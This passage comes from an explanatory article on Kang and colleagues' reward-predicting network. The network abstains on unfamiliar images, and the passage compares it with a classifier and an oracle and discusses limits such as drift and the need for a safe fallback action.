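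The researchers tested this on four image datasets. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier and an "oracle" that abstained when its confidence fell below the best possible threshold. The oracle had an unfair advantage because the researchers adjusted its confidence using the unfamiliar test images.

The reward-predicting network, the ordinary classifier and the oracle earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did. The network's lead in reward over the classifier also grew, and was large compared with how far the network fell short of the oracle.

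The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline, however, because nothing in its training rewarded abstaining. A fairer baseline would abstain whenever its confidence was below 80%, without access to the test images. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available for this task, and they wanted to show how much the choice of training target matters.

The design depends on the drift, which does not always occur, as the speckled faces showed. If an unfamiliar image produced a predicted reward of 50 for some class, the system would choose that class. Clipping the prediction to the largest possible reward, +1, would not help, because +1 is still higher than the 0 for abstaining.

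The method also needs an option that is safe in every situation. A robot arm holding a load might engage a brake, but a car on a freeway may have no such option, since stopping in a lane is also dangerous. Kang and colleagues tested only single decisions about images and left tasks with many steps to future research.
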